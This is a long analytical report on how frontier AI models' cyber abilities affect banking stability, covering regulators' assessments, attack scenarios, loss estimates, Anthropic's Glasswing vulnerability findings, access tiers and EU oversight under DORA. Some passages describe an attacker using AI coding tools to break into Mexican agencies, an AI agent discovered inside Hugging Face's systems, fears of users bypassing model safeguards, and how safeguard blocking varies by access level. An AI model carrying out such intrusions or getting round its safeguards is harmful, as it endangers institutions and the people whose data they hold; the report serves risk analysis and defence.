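Shorter official statements make much the same case in less detail. The Bank of England cites an IMF blog post of 7 May on the danger of shared dependencies, and the European Systemic Risk Board issued a formal but non-binding warning. The Bank of England's governor, Andrew Bailey, also chairs the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation among the major economies. In August he warned G20 finance officials in a letter that frontier models could make attacks faster, cheaper and easier to scale up, according to Slashdot's *Bank of England Chief Warns New AI Models Threaten Global Financial Stability* (2026). *New AI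 models pose risk to global financial system* (Fitzgerald, 2026) quotes him as saying that the risks "will not respect national borders".

Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, told Congress in June that frontier models had dramatically accelerated the discovery of flaws in critical infrastructure, including banks. Crisanto and colleagues, who report her testimony, do not estimate what this could cost in the United States.

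### Scale, more than new kinds of attack

Adrian and colleagues worry that AI lets attackers use familiar methods more quickly and widely, so that one flaw in a popular program could lead to dozens of break-ins on the same day. They are less worried about new kinds of attack.

In one Bank of England scenario, large banks use AI to keep up with their own repairs, but smaller suppliers don't. An attack on a shared supplier, or a supplier's decision to shut down as a precaution, then stops several banks at once, even though the banks defend themselves well. A failure in telecoms or energy could have the same effect.

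Attacks could also cause losses at banks by disrupting their borrowers. If an attack stops a manufacturer from shipping goods for a month, it may miss a loan payment even though its bank's computers still work. The Bank of England expects such losses to stay manageable in its most favourable scenario.

The European Systemic Risk Board also describes two slower effects, though it gives no figures for either. Banks would have to spend more each year on security staff and investigations, leaving them less profit to absorb other losses. Investors who came to see European banks as poorly defended might also charge them more to borrow.

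The five assessments reach similar conclusions, but they share sources, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be from independent studies. All five use the UK AI Security Institute's tests and treat Claude Mythos Preview as a leading example. Crisanto and colleagues also draw on the IMF note, the other BIS paper and the Bank of England's report. If the institute's tests overstate what models can do against a real bank, all five probably err in the same direction.

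### A structural change or faster execution

The European Systemic Risk Board describes a "structural increase" in systemic cyber risk. Crisanto and colleagues conclude that the foundations of cyber resilience still hold, but that firms need to apply them faster and more intensively. These claims are partly compatible, because the Board is describing the level of risk while Crisanto and colleagues are describing the controls that reduce it. But they disagree about whether a bank can return to its old level of risk by applying the same controls faster.

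A series of break-ins at Mexican government agencies suggests that familiar security controls can still do much to protect against attackers who use AI. Crisanto and colleagues take the case from the security company Gambit Security. Between December 2025 and February 2026, one attacker used Claude Code and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to break into nine agencies and steal more than 150 gigabytes of data on up to 195 million people. That exceeds Mexico's population, so the total presumably includes duplicates or people who have died. AI did much of the technical work, but patching, changing passwords and dividing networks could have dealt with many of the agencies' weaknesses.

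Working faster has limits, though. The Board warns of "unpatchable" windows, in which attackers can use a patch to develop an exploit before a bank can test and install the patch. The bank can put barriers around the affected system, which is also established practice, but the flaw remains until the patch is installed.

Banks' dependence on shared suppliers is a stronger argument for the Board's view. A bank that follows every recommendation still stops operating if its only payment software provider does, so faster work inside each bank does not remove this part of the risk. Crisanto and colleagues accept this and want banks to map their critical dependencies and run tests with the providers.

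Aldasoro and colleagues explain why banks acting separately would probably do too little to find flaws in shared software. Suppose 100 banks use the same free code library, and a thorough search for flaws would cost £300,000 and save each bank £20,000 in expected losses. The banks would save £2 million between them, but no single bank would gain enough to pay for the search. Aldasoro and colleagues therefore see a case for coordinating searches and sharing the results.

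The Board wants AI companies, software makers, volunteer maintainers, banks and public authorities to act together, with coordination at EU level. Crisanto and colleagues find that most authorities have chosen to reinforce existing rules instead of writing new ones for AI, and they support this approach. Adrian and colleagues also want existing measures scaled up, but they don't rule out a more fundamental overhaul over the next few years.

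The authorities' decision to reinforce existing rules is weak evidence that those rules are adequate. Officials had only a few months to respond, and new rules take years to write, so reinforcing the old ones was the quickest option whether or not they will be enough.

### How long attackers might keep an advantage

The European Systemic Risk Board expects attackers to have a "decisive" advantage in the short to medium term. Defenders have to test changes, wait for vendors and work around legacy systems, while attackers can use a new model immediately. The Board thinks defenders will probably benefit more over a longer period, as it says they did from earlier technologies.

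It doesn't say how many years the danger would last, although that would affect what banks should do. A bank might put barriers around an old system and wait if the danger passes in two or three years, but replacing the system looks much better if the danger lasts ten.

The Bank of England is less sure that attackers are ahead. It wrote in July that defenders might, for now, be able to use frontier AI more easily than attackers, because AI companies restricted their best models and charged a lot for heavy use. It expected these barriers only to delay misuse. Criminals can steal accounts or get around safeguards, prices tend to fall, and open-weight models are only months behind the best ones. Because they are also cheaper to run, open-weight models could become dangerous before they fully catch up.

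The two institutions are partly measuring different things. Defenders can have better access to AI models than attackers and still benefit from them more slowly, because a bank that finds a flaw is no safer until someone has tested and installed a fix, while an attacker can skip that work.

Aldasoro and colleagues give another reason to expect trouble even if both sides adopt AI at the same pace. A defender has to protect every system all the time, while an attacker needs only one way in. A simplified example shows how much this matters. Suppose a bank has 50 unfixed weaknesses and an attacker has a 1 percent chance of finding each one. The chance of finding at least one is

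1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 39 percent

Now suppose AI helps the bank fix 40 of the 50, but raises the attacker's chance of finding each remaining weakness to 10 percent. The attacker's chance of success becomes

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65 percent

The bank has removed 80 percent of its weaknesses and is still in more danger than before. It would have to get down to four weaknesses to be safer than at the start. These numbers are hypothetical, but they show how the Board could be right about both periods. Attackers gain while many old weaknesses remain, but defenders gain if they eventually remove nearly all of them. A bank that keeps adding new code or can't repair its old systems may never get that far.

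Future models could also prove the forecast wrong. The Board points out that developers trained the spring's models to write good code, not to find weaknesses in it, so models trained specifically to find flaws could be even more capable. Crisanto and colleagues note that OpenAI trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to refuse fewer legitimate security requests, so that model doesn't test this idea.

In November the Bank of England reported that cyber and operational risks had "risen significantly" since July, and it singled out progress in AI agents and open-weight models. Better open-weight models weaken the Bank's earlier argument that restricted access gives defenders an advantage.

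The Bank also warned that AI investment is tying financial firms together in complex and opaque ways, and that several weaknesses could emerge at the same time. Bailey had similarly warned in August that concentrated investments could lead to a market correction, according to TechRadar's *Bank of England head warns AI threatens financial stability*. A fall in AI companies' share prices could leave banks short of cash during a cyberattack.

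### Scenarios from London and Frankfurt

The Bank of England's three scenarios differ in how well defenders keep up:

- **Defenders stay ahead.** Models gain few new abilities for attack, criminals don't get them quickly, and firms adapt in time. The backlog of unfixed flaws stays roughly stable. Banks still have to patch constantly, and they come to depend on a handful of AI companies for their defence.
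- **Shared dependencies fail.** Models improve but still can't reliably attack well-defended targets by themselves. Large banks cope, while weaker suppliers and other industries spread disruption among them.
- **Attackers pull ahead.** Models improve quickly, leak or appear in open-weight form, and firms adapt too slowly. The backlog rises sharply, several firms suffer attacks through similar flaws, and suppliers can't help all their customers at once.

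Banks have to patch much more often in all three outcomes, so even the best one brings more failed updates and outages than before. Bank of America's chief executive blamed hurried patching for his industry's problems in November, which is at least consistent with that forecast.

If each of the Bank's three factors could turn out well or badly, there would be eight combinations, but its scenarios cover only three. In one of the missing combinations, models improve slowly but spread quickly, and banks are slow to adapt. That would resemble the autumn's attacks in Britain, where criminals used cheap open models and familiar methods.

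The European Systemic Risk Board instead varies the attacker and the motive across its scenarios. In the mildest, criminals attack crypto companies and small, weakly defended banks one by one. The financial system keeps working, but as customers leave the small banks, rating agencies downgrade them, which raises the banks' borrowing costs and drives away more money.

In the espionage scenario, a few powerful states keep the best models for their intelligence services. Within three months, their spies have lasting access to most large EU banks and financial authorities. Banks notice anomalies but dismiss them as noise. Central banks detect more attacks but remain convinced that nobody has got in. Payments continue normally. Over several years, foreign firms use the stolen information to win business from European ones.

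This assumes that intelligence services would pass secrets to commercial banks, which is far from certain. The access may be more dangerous than the lost business, because a state that has spent two years secretly reading a bank's documents could later use the same access to stop payments or alter records.

In the most severe scenario, a hostile state gets a fully working frontier model. Western intelligence services expect the state to attack the defence industry, energy and water, but it quietly enters payment and settlement systems. When it fears that others will soon have the model, it attacks early with whatever access it has. It spreads false information at the same time and leaks the model to criminals and activists, who join the attack. Backup arrangements fail, and the financial system suffers severe short-term and long-term damage.

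The Board doesn't say how long the outage lasts, how much the missing payments are worth or which banks run short of cash, so the scenario is hard to compare with the payment simulations of Eisenbach and colleagues.

The three scenarios are meant to help officials discuss how an attack might develop. The Board says they aren't predictions and attaches no probability to any of them. Their order of severity doesn't indicate how likely they are. The mildest scenario requires little more than criminals with better tools, while the most severe requires a state to obtain the model, misjudgements by intelligence services and the failure of several backups. If five such conditions were independent and each had a 50 percent chance, all five would occur about 3 percent of the time. At 80 percent each, the figure would be about 33 percent.

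### Estimates of losses

The best-known estimates of what cyberattacks could cost the financial system predate Claude Mythos Preview by about two years or more.

In 2018 IMF economists estimated how often attacks hit financial firms and how much each one cost, then simulated a year's losses. The average was about $100 billion worldwide, or roughly 9 percent of banks' net income. In a severe scenario, where attacks were twice as frequent and spread more easily, losses were $270 billion to $350 billion. Doubling the frequency alone would raise the average to about $200 billion, so the rest of the increase comes from assuming that attacks spread more easily.

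In its *Global Financial Stability Report* of April 2024, the IMF fitted a statistical model to the largest cyber losses on record and found that the extreme losses a firm might suffer had more than quadrupled since 2017, to $2.5 billion. A loss of that size could bankrupt a small bank, but it is less than 1 percent of JPMorgan's equity.

The 2024 report also put financial firms' direct losses from reported incidents at about $12 billion over two decades, or around $0.6 billion a year. The average in the 2018 simulation was over 150 times that. Firms don't report every loss, and direct losses exclude lost customers and the replacement of equipment. The 2018 simulation also extrapolated from sparse data. Even so, a gap this large means at least one figure is a poor guide to the total cost.

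In October 2023 the insurance market Lloyd's published a scenario, developed with the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies, in which attackers disrupt a major financial payments system. The estimated loss to the world economy is $3.5 trillion over five years, or about 0.6 percent of its output in that time. This is the average loss across three levels of severity, weighted by their estimated likelihood, with losses ranging from $2.2 trillion to $16 trillion.

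The Lloyd's estimate comes closest to describing systemic harm, because it includes lost output as well as the costs to the firms attacked. But the result depends mostly on how severe a disruption the modellers assumed, and the worst case is over seven times as costly as the mildest.

None of the five assessments from 2026 updates these estimates. Adrian and colleagues cite the IMF's 2024 report several times but don't revise its loss figures. They recommend that authorities simulate how a long outage would affect banks' capital and cash. Those simulations could eventually produce better estimates.

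Updating these estimates would require more than assuming a higher number of attacks. The Lloyd's figure describes the cost of a successful attack, so cheaper attacks would make that cost more likely but not necessarily larger. The IMF's 2018 average would rise with the frequency of attacks, but systemic risk also depends on whether the losses occur at the same time.

### How good the evidence is

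Most of the numbers in the assessments measure how many flaws people find or how well models do in tests, and few measure harm to banks.

The Bank of England reports that Anthropic had used Claude Mythos Preview to identify 23,019 possible vulnerabilities in open-source software by 22 May. Anthropic had disclosed 1,596 of them, or about 7 percent, to the software's maintainers. The rest may include false alarms and duplicates, as well as real flaws that nobody had found time to check. The total is good evidence that a lot of software will need repair, but it is of little use for estimating how many banks an attacker could enter.

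Such figures depend heavily on the baseline, as two estimates for Firefox show. The Bank of England, citing the browser's maker, Mozilla, reports 423 bug fixes in a month, around 20 times the normal rate. Aldasoro and colleagues found that monthly security fixes rose sixfold after Anthropic announced the model. If both describe the same peak, the baseline was about 21 fixes a month for the Bank and about 70 for Aldasoro and colleagues. Most likely, the baselines come from different periods and fixes were already rising before the announcement.

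Figures from security companies have also changed meaning when repeated. Adrian and colleagues cite CrowdStrike for an 89 percent rise in activity by "AI-enabled adversaries" between 2024 and 2025. Crisanto and colleagues describe this as an 89 percent rise in AI-enabled attacks. The two are different because a group that uses AI to write emails may carry out many attacks without AI.

The two papers also differ on how CrowdStrike's 29-minute average for attackers to move from one machine to another compares with the previous year's. Adrian and colleagues report a 65 percent reduction in time, while Crisanto and colleagues report a 65 percent increase in speed. The second description fits the previous year's average of 48 minutes, from which the time fell by about 40 percent. The reduction given in the IMF note is therefore too large.

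Share prices are even harder to interpret. Aldasoro and colleagues calculated how much the shares of cybersecurity companies moved after accounting for movements in the wider technology market. The shares fell sharply after Anthropic's announcement, although greater cyber risk should raise demand for security products. Investors may have expected AI to make existing products obsolete, as many observers concluded, or they may have thought that companies could now defend themselves more cheaply, which would be good news for banks. The fall in prices is consistent with both explanations.

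Financial firms were already worried about cyberattacks before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. In the Bank of England's *Systemic Risk Survey Results* (2026), based on answers from 57 firms in January and February, 82 percent named a cyberattack among the five biggest risks to the British financial system and 26 percent ranked cyber risk first. Later research by the Bank and the FCA found that 88 percent of responding firms expected frontier AI's cyber abilities to have a moderate or high impact on their risks within two years, according to Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026). The two surveys asked different questions, so they don't show how much concern has grown.

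The European Systemic Risk Board admits that there is little data on how frontier models perform in the real world, but considers the available evidence consistent. Much of that evidence comes from the companies that make the models or from partners with early access. They know the models best, but they benefit when people believe the models are powerful.

Some of the evidence is also out of date. In July the Bank of England cited a report by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, as a sign that advanced agents still struggled to operate reliably and covertly in demanding conditions. The same month, Hugging Face discovered the OpenAI agent in its systems. Crisanto and colleagues treat the incident as preliminary evidence that abilities seen in tests carry over to real targets. They also note that OpenAI had relaxed the usual safeguards and given the agent a lot of computing power,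 so a criminal with a public model would not have had the same advantages.

The evidence is therefore strongest that people can now find and exploit flaws faster. It also supports the claim that many banks share the technology in which those flaws appear. The claim that these two facts have made a systemic event much more likely is reasonable, but it remains expert judgement.

### From model capability to the chance of a crisis

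None of the five assessments calculates how much a given improvement in AI models changes the probability of a financial crisis. A simple version of the calculation shows why that would be difficult. The expected number of crises a year is roughly

serious attempts per year × chance that an attempt disrupts a major institution × chance that the disruption spreads widely × chance that wide disruption becomes a crisis

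The table uses two hypothetical sets of values.

| Input | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Serious attempts per year | 10 | 200 |
| Chance that an attempt disrupts a major institution | 0.1% | 2% |
| Chance that the disruption spreads widely | 5% | 30% |
| Chance that wide disruption becomes a crisis | 2% | 20% |
| **Expected frequency of a crisis** | **Once in 100,000 years** | **About once in 4 years** |

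The results differ by a factor of 24,000, although no single input differs by more than a factor of 20. The high case looks implausible given experience so far, since it implies four successful disruptions of major institutions every year. But past attacks are weaker evidence of what attackers could do with better models.

AI mostly affects the number of attempted cyberattacks and their chance of success. The AI Security Institute's network tests come closest to measuring that chance, but only in undefended networks. Simulations of missing payments help estimate the chance that disruption spreads, but they assume that an attack has happened. The chance that wide disruption becomes a financial crisis is the hardest to estimate, because no cyberattack has yet caused one.

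A relative change in risk might be easier to estimate. If AI led to ten times as many attempts and made each one three times as likely to succeed, crises would become about 30 times as frequent. A type of crisis that used to happen once in 100,000 years would then happen about once in 3,300, which is still negligible, but one that used to happen once in 1,000 years would happen about once in 33, making it one of the main threats to the financial system. Judging the danger therefore requires some idea of how large the risk was before, as well as how much AI helps attackers.

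Two exercises in Britain should improve estimates of how far a disruption would spread. The Bank of England's *Cyber and Operational Resilience Stress Test (CORST)* describes a test, under way since April, of what would happen if a cloud provider and other suppliers failed. The Bank plans to publish the findings in summer 2027, and its 2027 test will include a frontier AI scenario, according to Business Quarter. Both exercises start from a disruption, so they should reveal less about how often attackers could cause one.

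## Using the same models for defence, and who has access

How often attacks succeed also depends on how banks and software makers use the same models. A model that can find a flaw for an attacker can also find it for the software's owner, who can fix it. In 2026, AI companies gave selected defenders early access to their strongest models for this purpose. So far, the models have found flaws much faster than people have fixed them.

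### How defenders use the models

To check its own software, a bank gives the model access to the code. Older scanning programs mostly look for known patterns of bad code. Anthropic's tool Claude Security instead follows data from one part of a program to another, as the company's *Claude Security is now in public beta* explains. For example, it might detect that one file checks the amount of a payment and another lets the user change it afterwards.

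For each suspected flaw, the tool provides a confidence rating, a severity rating, instructions for reproducing the flaw and a draft patch. A person must then approve the patch, according to Anthropic's *Claude Security*.

Large searches also need a "harness", a program that directs the model. The one Anthropic shares with qualifying customers maps the code, runs many copies of the model to search different parts, and sorts the results. A separate tool identifies likely targets so that the search can start there.

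Models can also help defenders once an attacker is inside, because a bank's systems produce far more alerts and log entries than its staff can read. Crisanto and colleagues report that Hugging Face, after its break-in in July, used AI to analyse more than 17,000 events in hours instead of days.

There is little evidence from banks. JPMorganChase has been a partner in Anthropic's defensive programme since its launch, but Anthropic's May update doesn't give the number of flaws any bank found or fixed. It describes one success at an unnamed partner bank, where Claude Mythos Preview helped stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer after someone took over a customer's email account and made fake phone calls. This is Anthropic's own account, and the case concerns fraud rather than software flaws. The firms in the FCA's review found the models useful for tracing hidden dependencies, but their experts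 rejected many of the reported flaws.

### What Project Glasswing has found

Anthropic's programme, Project Glasswing, began in April with large technology companies, JPMorganChase and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic promised them up to $100 million in free use of Mythos Preview.

Anthropic says that it and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities by 22 May. Cloudflare, which protects and delivers websites for other companies, found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them high or critical. Its staff thought the model raised fewer false alarms than human testers.

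In October, Anthropic reported at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, plus 5,500 from its own searches of open-source software, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026). More than 33,000 of these were of high or critical severity. Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher because only some partners answered its survey. Outsiders can't check most of these figures because they come from the companies themselves.

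Firefox is easier to check because its maker, Mozilla, publishes its security fixes. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, found 22 vulnerabilities in two weeks early in 2026, 14 of which Mozilla rated high-severity. While testing Mythos Preview, Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150. These fixes probably explain much of the sixfold rise in monthly security fixes that Aldasoro and colleagues found. Firefox is close to the best case, though, because Mozilla controls the code and most copies update themselves.

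Progress is much slower in open-source software that volunteers maintain. The table compares Anthropic's counts from May and November. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) recorded the May count at the time, and the November count comes from Anthropic (2026).

| Open-source flaws | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected by the models | 23,019 | 37,966 |
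| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched, as far as Anthropic knows | 97 | 629 |
| Reported, with no known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of reported flaws that had been patched rose from 6 to 12 percent, but the number still unpatched tripled. Between the two dates, Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day and maintainers patched about three.

Human work limits the pace at nearly every stage. Outside security firms reproduce the suspected flaws and judge their severity, and by November they had reviewed 6,376 of them, or 17 percent. Anthropic sent another 3,225 to maintainers without that review. Maintainers were already receiving many poor AI-written bug reports, and some asked Anthropic to slow down. By contrast, companies using Claude Security patched more than 2,100 flaws in its first three weeks, mainly because they were fixing their own code. A bank can probably fix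 its own programs faster than it can get fixes for the open-source libraries they use.

Anthropic said in June that it would gradually shift its support from finding flaws to fixing them. In August it offered $35 million in credits for open-source security, partly to automate patching, but kept the rule that a person must approve each patch, TNW (2026) reports. The rule slows repairs, but it is sensible because AI-written patches can introduce new risks, as shown by work from the security companies 1Password and Veracode that The Hacker News cites.

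### How many of the findings matter

The most detailed criticism comes from VulnCheck, whose figures on exploited flaws appeared earlier. Its *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) points out that Anthropic's detailed ledger marks only 217 flaws as fixed, while the headline figure is 629. The number of repairs is therefore uncertain by a factor of almost three.

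The model also overstates the severity of flaws. Of the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated by September, Claude rated 91.5 percent as high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3 percent that way (Garrity, 2026, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*). A bank that prioritised repairs by the model's ratings alone would spend a lot of time on less serious flaws.

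Anthropic reports that 94.2 percent of the findings its outside firms reviewed were real. It counts a flaw as real even if someone else has already reported it or the maintainer doesn't plan to fix it. VulnCheck doubts the figure because so many findings were duplicates, but duplicates can count as real under Anthropic's definition. The rate is weak evidence of how accurate reports are when they skip the review. The maintainers of cURL rejected 19 of 34 published reports from a newer Anthropic service that leaves the checking to them. They confirmed six as low-severity flaws and had yet to assess the other nine.

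VulnCheck also traced the discovery of 442 published vulnerabilities to Anthropic and found that attackers had used only two. It takes this as a sign that the danger is overstated. That may be right, but the number would also be low if maintainers had fixed the flaws before attackers could use them, which is the purpose of the programme.

In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier welcomes the discoveries but calls the refusal to release details "a big problem". Anthropic argues that publishing an unpatched flaw would help attackers, and software makers normally get 90 days to fix one. That was a good reason to withhold details in May, but it gets weaker as the flaws get older.

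### Who could use the models in 2026

OpenAI began its programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, on 5 February. OpenAI checks users' identities and then refuses fewer of their legitimate security requests. Anthropic was more restrictive at first, and from 7 April it let only selected organisations use Mythos Preview. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to everyone on 23 April, and on 7 May it gave selected defenders of critical infrastructure a more permissive version, GPT-5.5-Cyber.

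Early access went mostly to American institutions, and at first neither company offered it to EU counterparts, according to the European Systemic Risk Board. On 2 June Anthropic extended Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries. They included the New York Stock Exchange and Swift, which carries payment messages between banks. Some EU countries still had no access.

On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public. It is the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which selected defenders received with some safeguards lifted. Three days later the US government ordered Anthropic to keep both models from all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States. Officials feared that people could bypass Fable 5's safeguards and use it to find vulnerabilities. The order also applied to Anthropic's foreign employees, DW reports.

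Anthropic responded by shutting off both models for everyone, including American customers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The timeline in Crisanto and colleagues mentions only users who weren't US citizens.

The government relented in two steps. Fortune (2026) reports that on 26 June it first cleared Mythos 5 for "certain trusted partners" but did not mention Fable 5. The partners were about 100 vetted American organisations, including banks. The same day, OpenAI previewed its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners and told the government who they were.

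According to Bove (2026), Anthropic announced on 30 June that the government had lifted the controls, and it restored Fable 5 worldwide the next day. Foreign users in the programme could also use Mythos 5 again. Anthropic had added a safeguard against the bypass that worried officials. The European Systemic Risk Board's July report describes Anthropic's access as revoked, but this stopped being true on 1 July.

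Anthropic replaced its invitation system on 6 October with three levels of access, for which organisations can apply:

- **Defense Access** covers work such as analysing malicious software and responding to break-ins.
- **Red Team Access** adds authorised attacks on an organisation's own systems to test them.
- **Specialized Access** has the fewest safeguards and is for a limited number of verified organisations. Existing Glasswing members moved to this level.

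How much the safeguards block depends heavily on the user's access level. The Hacker News reports that in a test of 50 cyber tasks with Claude Opus 5.5, they blocked all 50 for ordinary users, 46 for users with Defense Access and none at the Red Team level, where the model completed 34. The tasks were presumably mostly attacks, so a bank could still use Defense Access to check code, but it would need Red Team access to have the model attack a copy of its network.

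Anthropic has since added Mythos 5.2, which it released in November, to every level. According to its help pages, organisations that use its business products can apply for any level, while individuals can apply only for Defense Access. By December a bank could therefore apply for the newest model without waiting for an invitation, but Anthropic still decided whether to approve the application.

### Depending on an AI developer

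AI companies now help decide which defenders get the best tools, as Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) observes. The events of June showed that a government can overrule the companies within a day. The harm was probably small, because Fable 5 and Mythos 5 had been available for only three days and few banks could have come to rely on them. A similar order could do much more damage after banks have used such models for several years.

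The effect of losing a model would depend on how much staff could still do without it. Suppose two relevant flaws reach a bank each day, and its staff can fix 2.5 a day with a model's help and 1.5 without it. If the bank loses the model for 19 days, as foreign users did in June, it builds up a backlog of about 10 flaws and needs another 19 days to clear it once access returns. If the bank had cut staff after adopting the model, so that they could still fix 2.5 a day with it but only 0.5 without it, the backlog would reach about 29 flaws and take 57 days to clear.

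The Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA), which supervises Australia's banks, raised this danger in a speech on 24 June, while the models were still unavailable in Australia. Crisanto and colleagues report that APRA described frontier AI as creating four risks at once: cyber, third-party, concentration and "sovereign access" risk. Sovereign access risk is the risk that a foreign government's decision cuts a bank off from a model it needs. APRA is concerned that such a decision could interrupt critical business processes, even if it had nothing to do with Australia.

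The European Systemic Risk Board worries more that governments could deliberately restrict access to the models. All but one of the leading AI providers it considers are based outside the EU, mostly in the United States and China. A government could threaten to withdraw a model to get its way in a dispute, or reserve the best features for its own banks. It could also permanently classify the models as technology with military uses, much as governments once did with encryption. The Board therefore thinks EU institutions can't assume they will get early access to future models.

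A cloud outage could cut off access to a model just as a government order could. Glasswing partners could reach Mythos Preview through Anthropic's own service or through the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. A bank that ran both its payment app and its AI monitoring on one of these clouds could lose both at once, just when it needed to know whether the outage was an attack. A second route to the same model would help in an outage, but not if the developer withdrew the model or raised its price. Once their free credits ran out, partners were to pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens.

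A bank can keep a second developer's model ready in case it loses access to the first, although one government could restrict both. An open-weight model on the bank's own machines is a more dependable backup, because nobody can withdraw it. In July such models were four to seven months behind the best ones on cyber tasks, but they may be good enough to sort alerts during an interruption.

### Whether attackers or defenders gain more

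Attackers need only one way in and can skip the testing that slows defenders down, but defenders also have advantages. They can let a model read private code that an attacker can only probe from outside. They may get a new model months before criminals get anything as good. Patching a flaw removes it permanently from every machine that installs the patch, and an attacker who has built an exploit for it has to start again.

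Anyone can read open-source code, so defenders' only advantage there is early access to the models. That access helps only if they use the time to install patches as well as find flaws. New software also brings new flaws, although Anthropic expects developers to catch more of them before release.

Much depends on whether attackers and defenders find the same flaws. Suppose an attacker's model finds 20 flaws in a product. If there is an 80 percent chance that defenders have already fixed any given one, the chance that at least one still works is

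1 − 0.8²⁰ ≈ 99 percent

If the chance is 99 percent for each flaw, the figure falls to

1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 18 percent

Defenders therefore do much better if their models find nearly everything that an attacker's model would find, and if they fix it first.

There is some evidence of overlap between the flaws Anthropic's models find and those others find. By November, Anthropic had marked more than 1,600 of the 7,349 findings in its public ledger (over a fifth) as duplicates. VulnCheck attributes this to other people finding the same flaws while Anthropic's reports waited. If so, fixing the flaws a model finds does take them away from attackers, but a flaw may not stay secret for long while its report waits.

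On this evidence, defenders are probably gaining in products like Firefox, where one organisation controls the code and can update most copies quickly. Attackers probably have the advantage in volunteer-run libraries and old bank systems, where flaws can go unfixed for months. Crisanto and colleagues also warn that AI tools can't make up for years of neglecting basic security.

### Small banks and poorer countries

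Large banks got access first, and they can also make better use of it. Suppose a model reports 500 possible flaws and each takes two hours to check. A large bank with 25 specialists could check them all in about a week, but a small bank with one specialist would need nearly six months, even with the same model.

Small banks may gain more from what their suppliers do. If the company that runs a small bank's core system uses a model to find and fix a flaw, all its customers benefit without checking anything themselves. The European Systemic Risk Board suggests that banks could extend existing joint security projects to the use of frontier models. APRA has asked organisations with early access to share what they learn with others.

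The gap between countries is at least as wide. Crisanto and colleagues name 14 of the countries that joined Glasswing in June, and India is the only one that isn't rich. Banks in poorer countries can still install patches from the programme, since updates to open-source software are free. But many of them rely on custom software from small suppliers, which Anthropic's searches of open-source code don't cover.

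## Oversight of providers, containment and recovery

A frontier model does little to protect a bank that won't pay people to check the model's findings and install the fixes. Banks have some reason to limit this spending, because part of the harm from a break-in falls on people and firms with no say in the bank's budget.

### Why banks spend too little on security

In the hypothetical example below, each £1 million a year that a bank spends on security halves its chance of a serious breach. A breach costs the bank £30 million and everyone else £90 million.

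| Security spending (£ million a year) | Chance of a breach per year | Spending plus the bank's expected loss (£ million) | Spending plus everyone's expected loss (£ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 3.0 | 12.0 |
| 1 | 5% | 2.5 | 7.0 |
| 2 | 2.5% | 2.75 | 5.0 |
| 3 | 1.25% | 3.4 | 4.5 |
| 4 | 0.6% | 4.2 | 4.75 |

The bank's managers are correct that spending £1 million is best for the bank, but society would do best if the bank spent £3 million. A second million would reduce the bank's expected losses by only £0.75 million and other people's by £2.25 million.

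Other factors also weaken a bank's incentive to spend on security. Customers can't see how well a bank protects itself, so they rarely choose one for being safer. Shareholders can't lose more than their shares are worth, and creditors or the state bear some of the losses beyond that. Cloud suppliers may have even less reason to spend, because their contracts typically give customers a discount on their bill after an outage rather than payment for lost business.

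There are no good estimates of how large the gap is in practice. Buch told the European Parliament in July that cyber resilience needs adequate resources and that high profits give banks room to invest, according to Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Bce*. Banks can therefore afford more security, but the example shows why they might not buy it.

Supervisors can make each bank meet a minimum standard, but if they look at one bank at a time, they can miss what the banks have in common. Suppose 40 banks all plan to call the same specialist firm after an attack, and the firm can help only five clients at once. Each plan looks sensible by itself, but if an attacker reaches all 40 banks through a shared supplier, 35 of the plans fail.

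The share of cyber incidents attributed to outside providers depends on which incidents and links are counted. About one in five cyber incidents at euro area banks began at an outside provider, according to EconoTimes' *ECB Warns Cyber Incidents at Tech Providers Could Hit Euro Area Banks* (2026). In France, 60 percent of serious incidents were linked to a provider directly or indirectly, according to První zprávy's *Evropské banky v zajetí amerických technologií. Pomůže regulace?* (2026).

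### The EU's powers under DORA

DORA lets three EU authorities, for banking, insurance and securities markets, directly oversee the technology suppliers they designate as critical. ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) explains how they chose the 19 companies. They used financial firms' registers of contracts to identify suppliers, then assessed how important each supplier's work was and how easily customers could replace that supplier. Suppliers could object before the final decision.

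Besides the three big cloud companies, the list includes Bloomberg, IBM, the telecoms company Orange and Tata Consultancy Services, according to National Technology News' *AWS, Google, Microsoft and others considered ‘critical’ tech providers to financial sector*. FIS, one of the companies that dominate American core banking, is also on it. Each supplier has a Lead Overseer from one of the three authorities, according to RegTech Analyst's *Who are critical ICT third-party providers under DORA?*

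The Lead Overseer can demand documents, question staff and inspect premises. If a supplier refuses to cooperate, the overseer can fine it up to 1 percent of its average daily worldwide turnover for each day of delay, for up to six months. For a company with revenue of $100 billion a year, that is about $2.7 million a day, or about $500 million over six months.

These fines can force a supplier to hand over information but not to make changes, which the overseer can only recommend. The supplier then has 60 days to say whether it will follow the recommendation or explain why it won't, and the overseer can make a refusal public. As a last resort, national supervisors can order banks to suspend or end their use of the service. That threat is hard to carry out against a large cloud provider, since banks might need years to move and the order could cause the disruption that DORA is meant to prevent.

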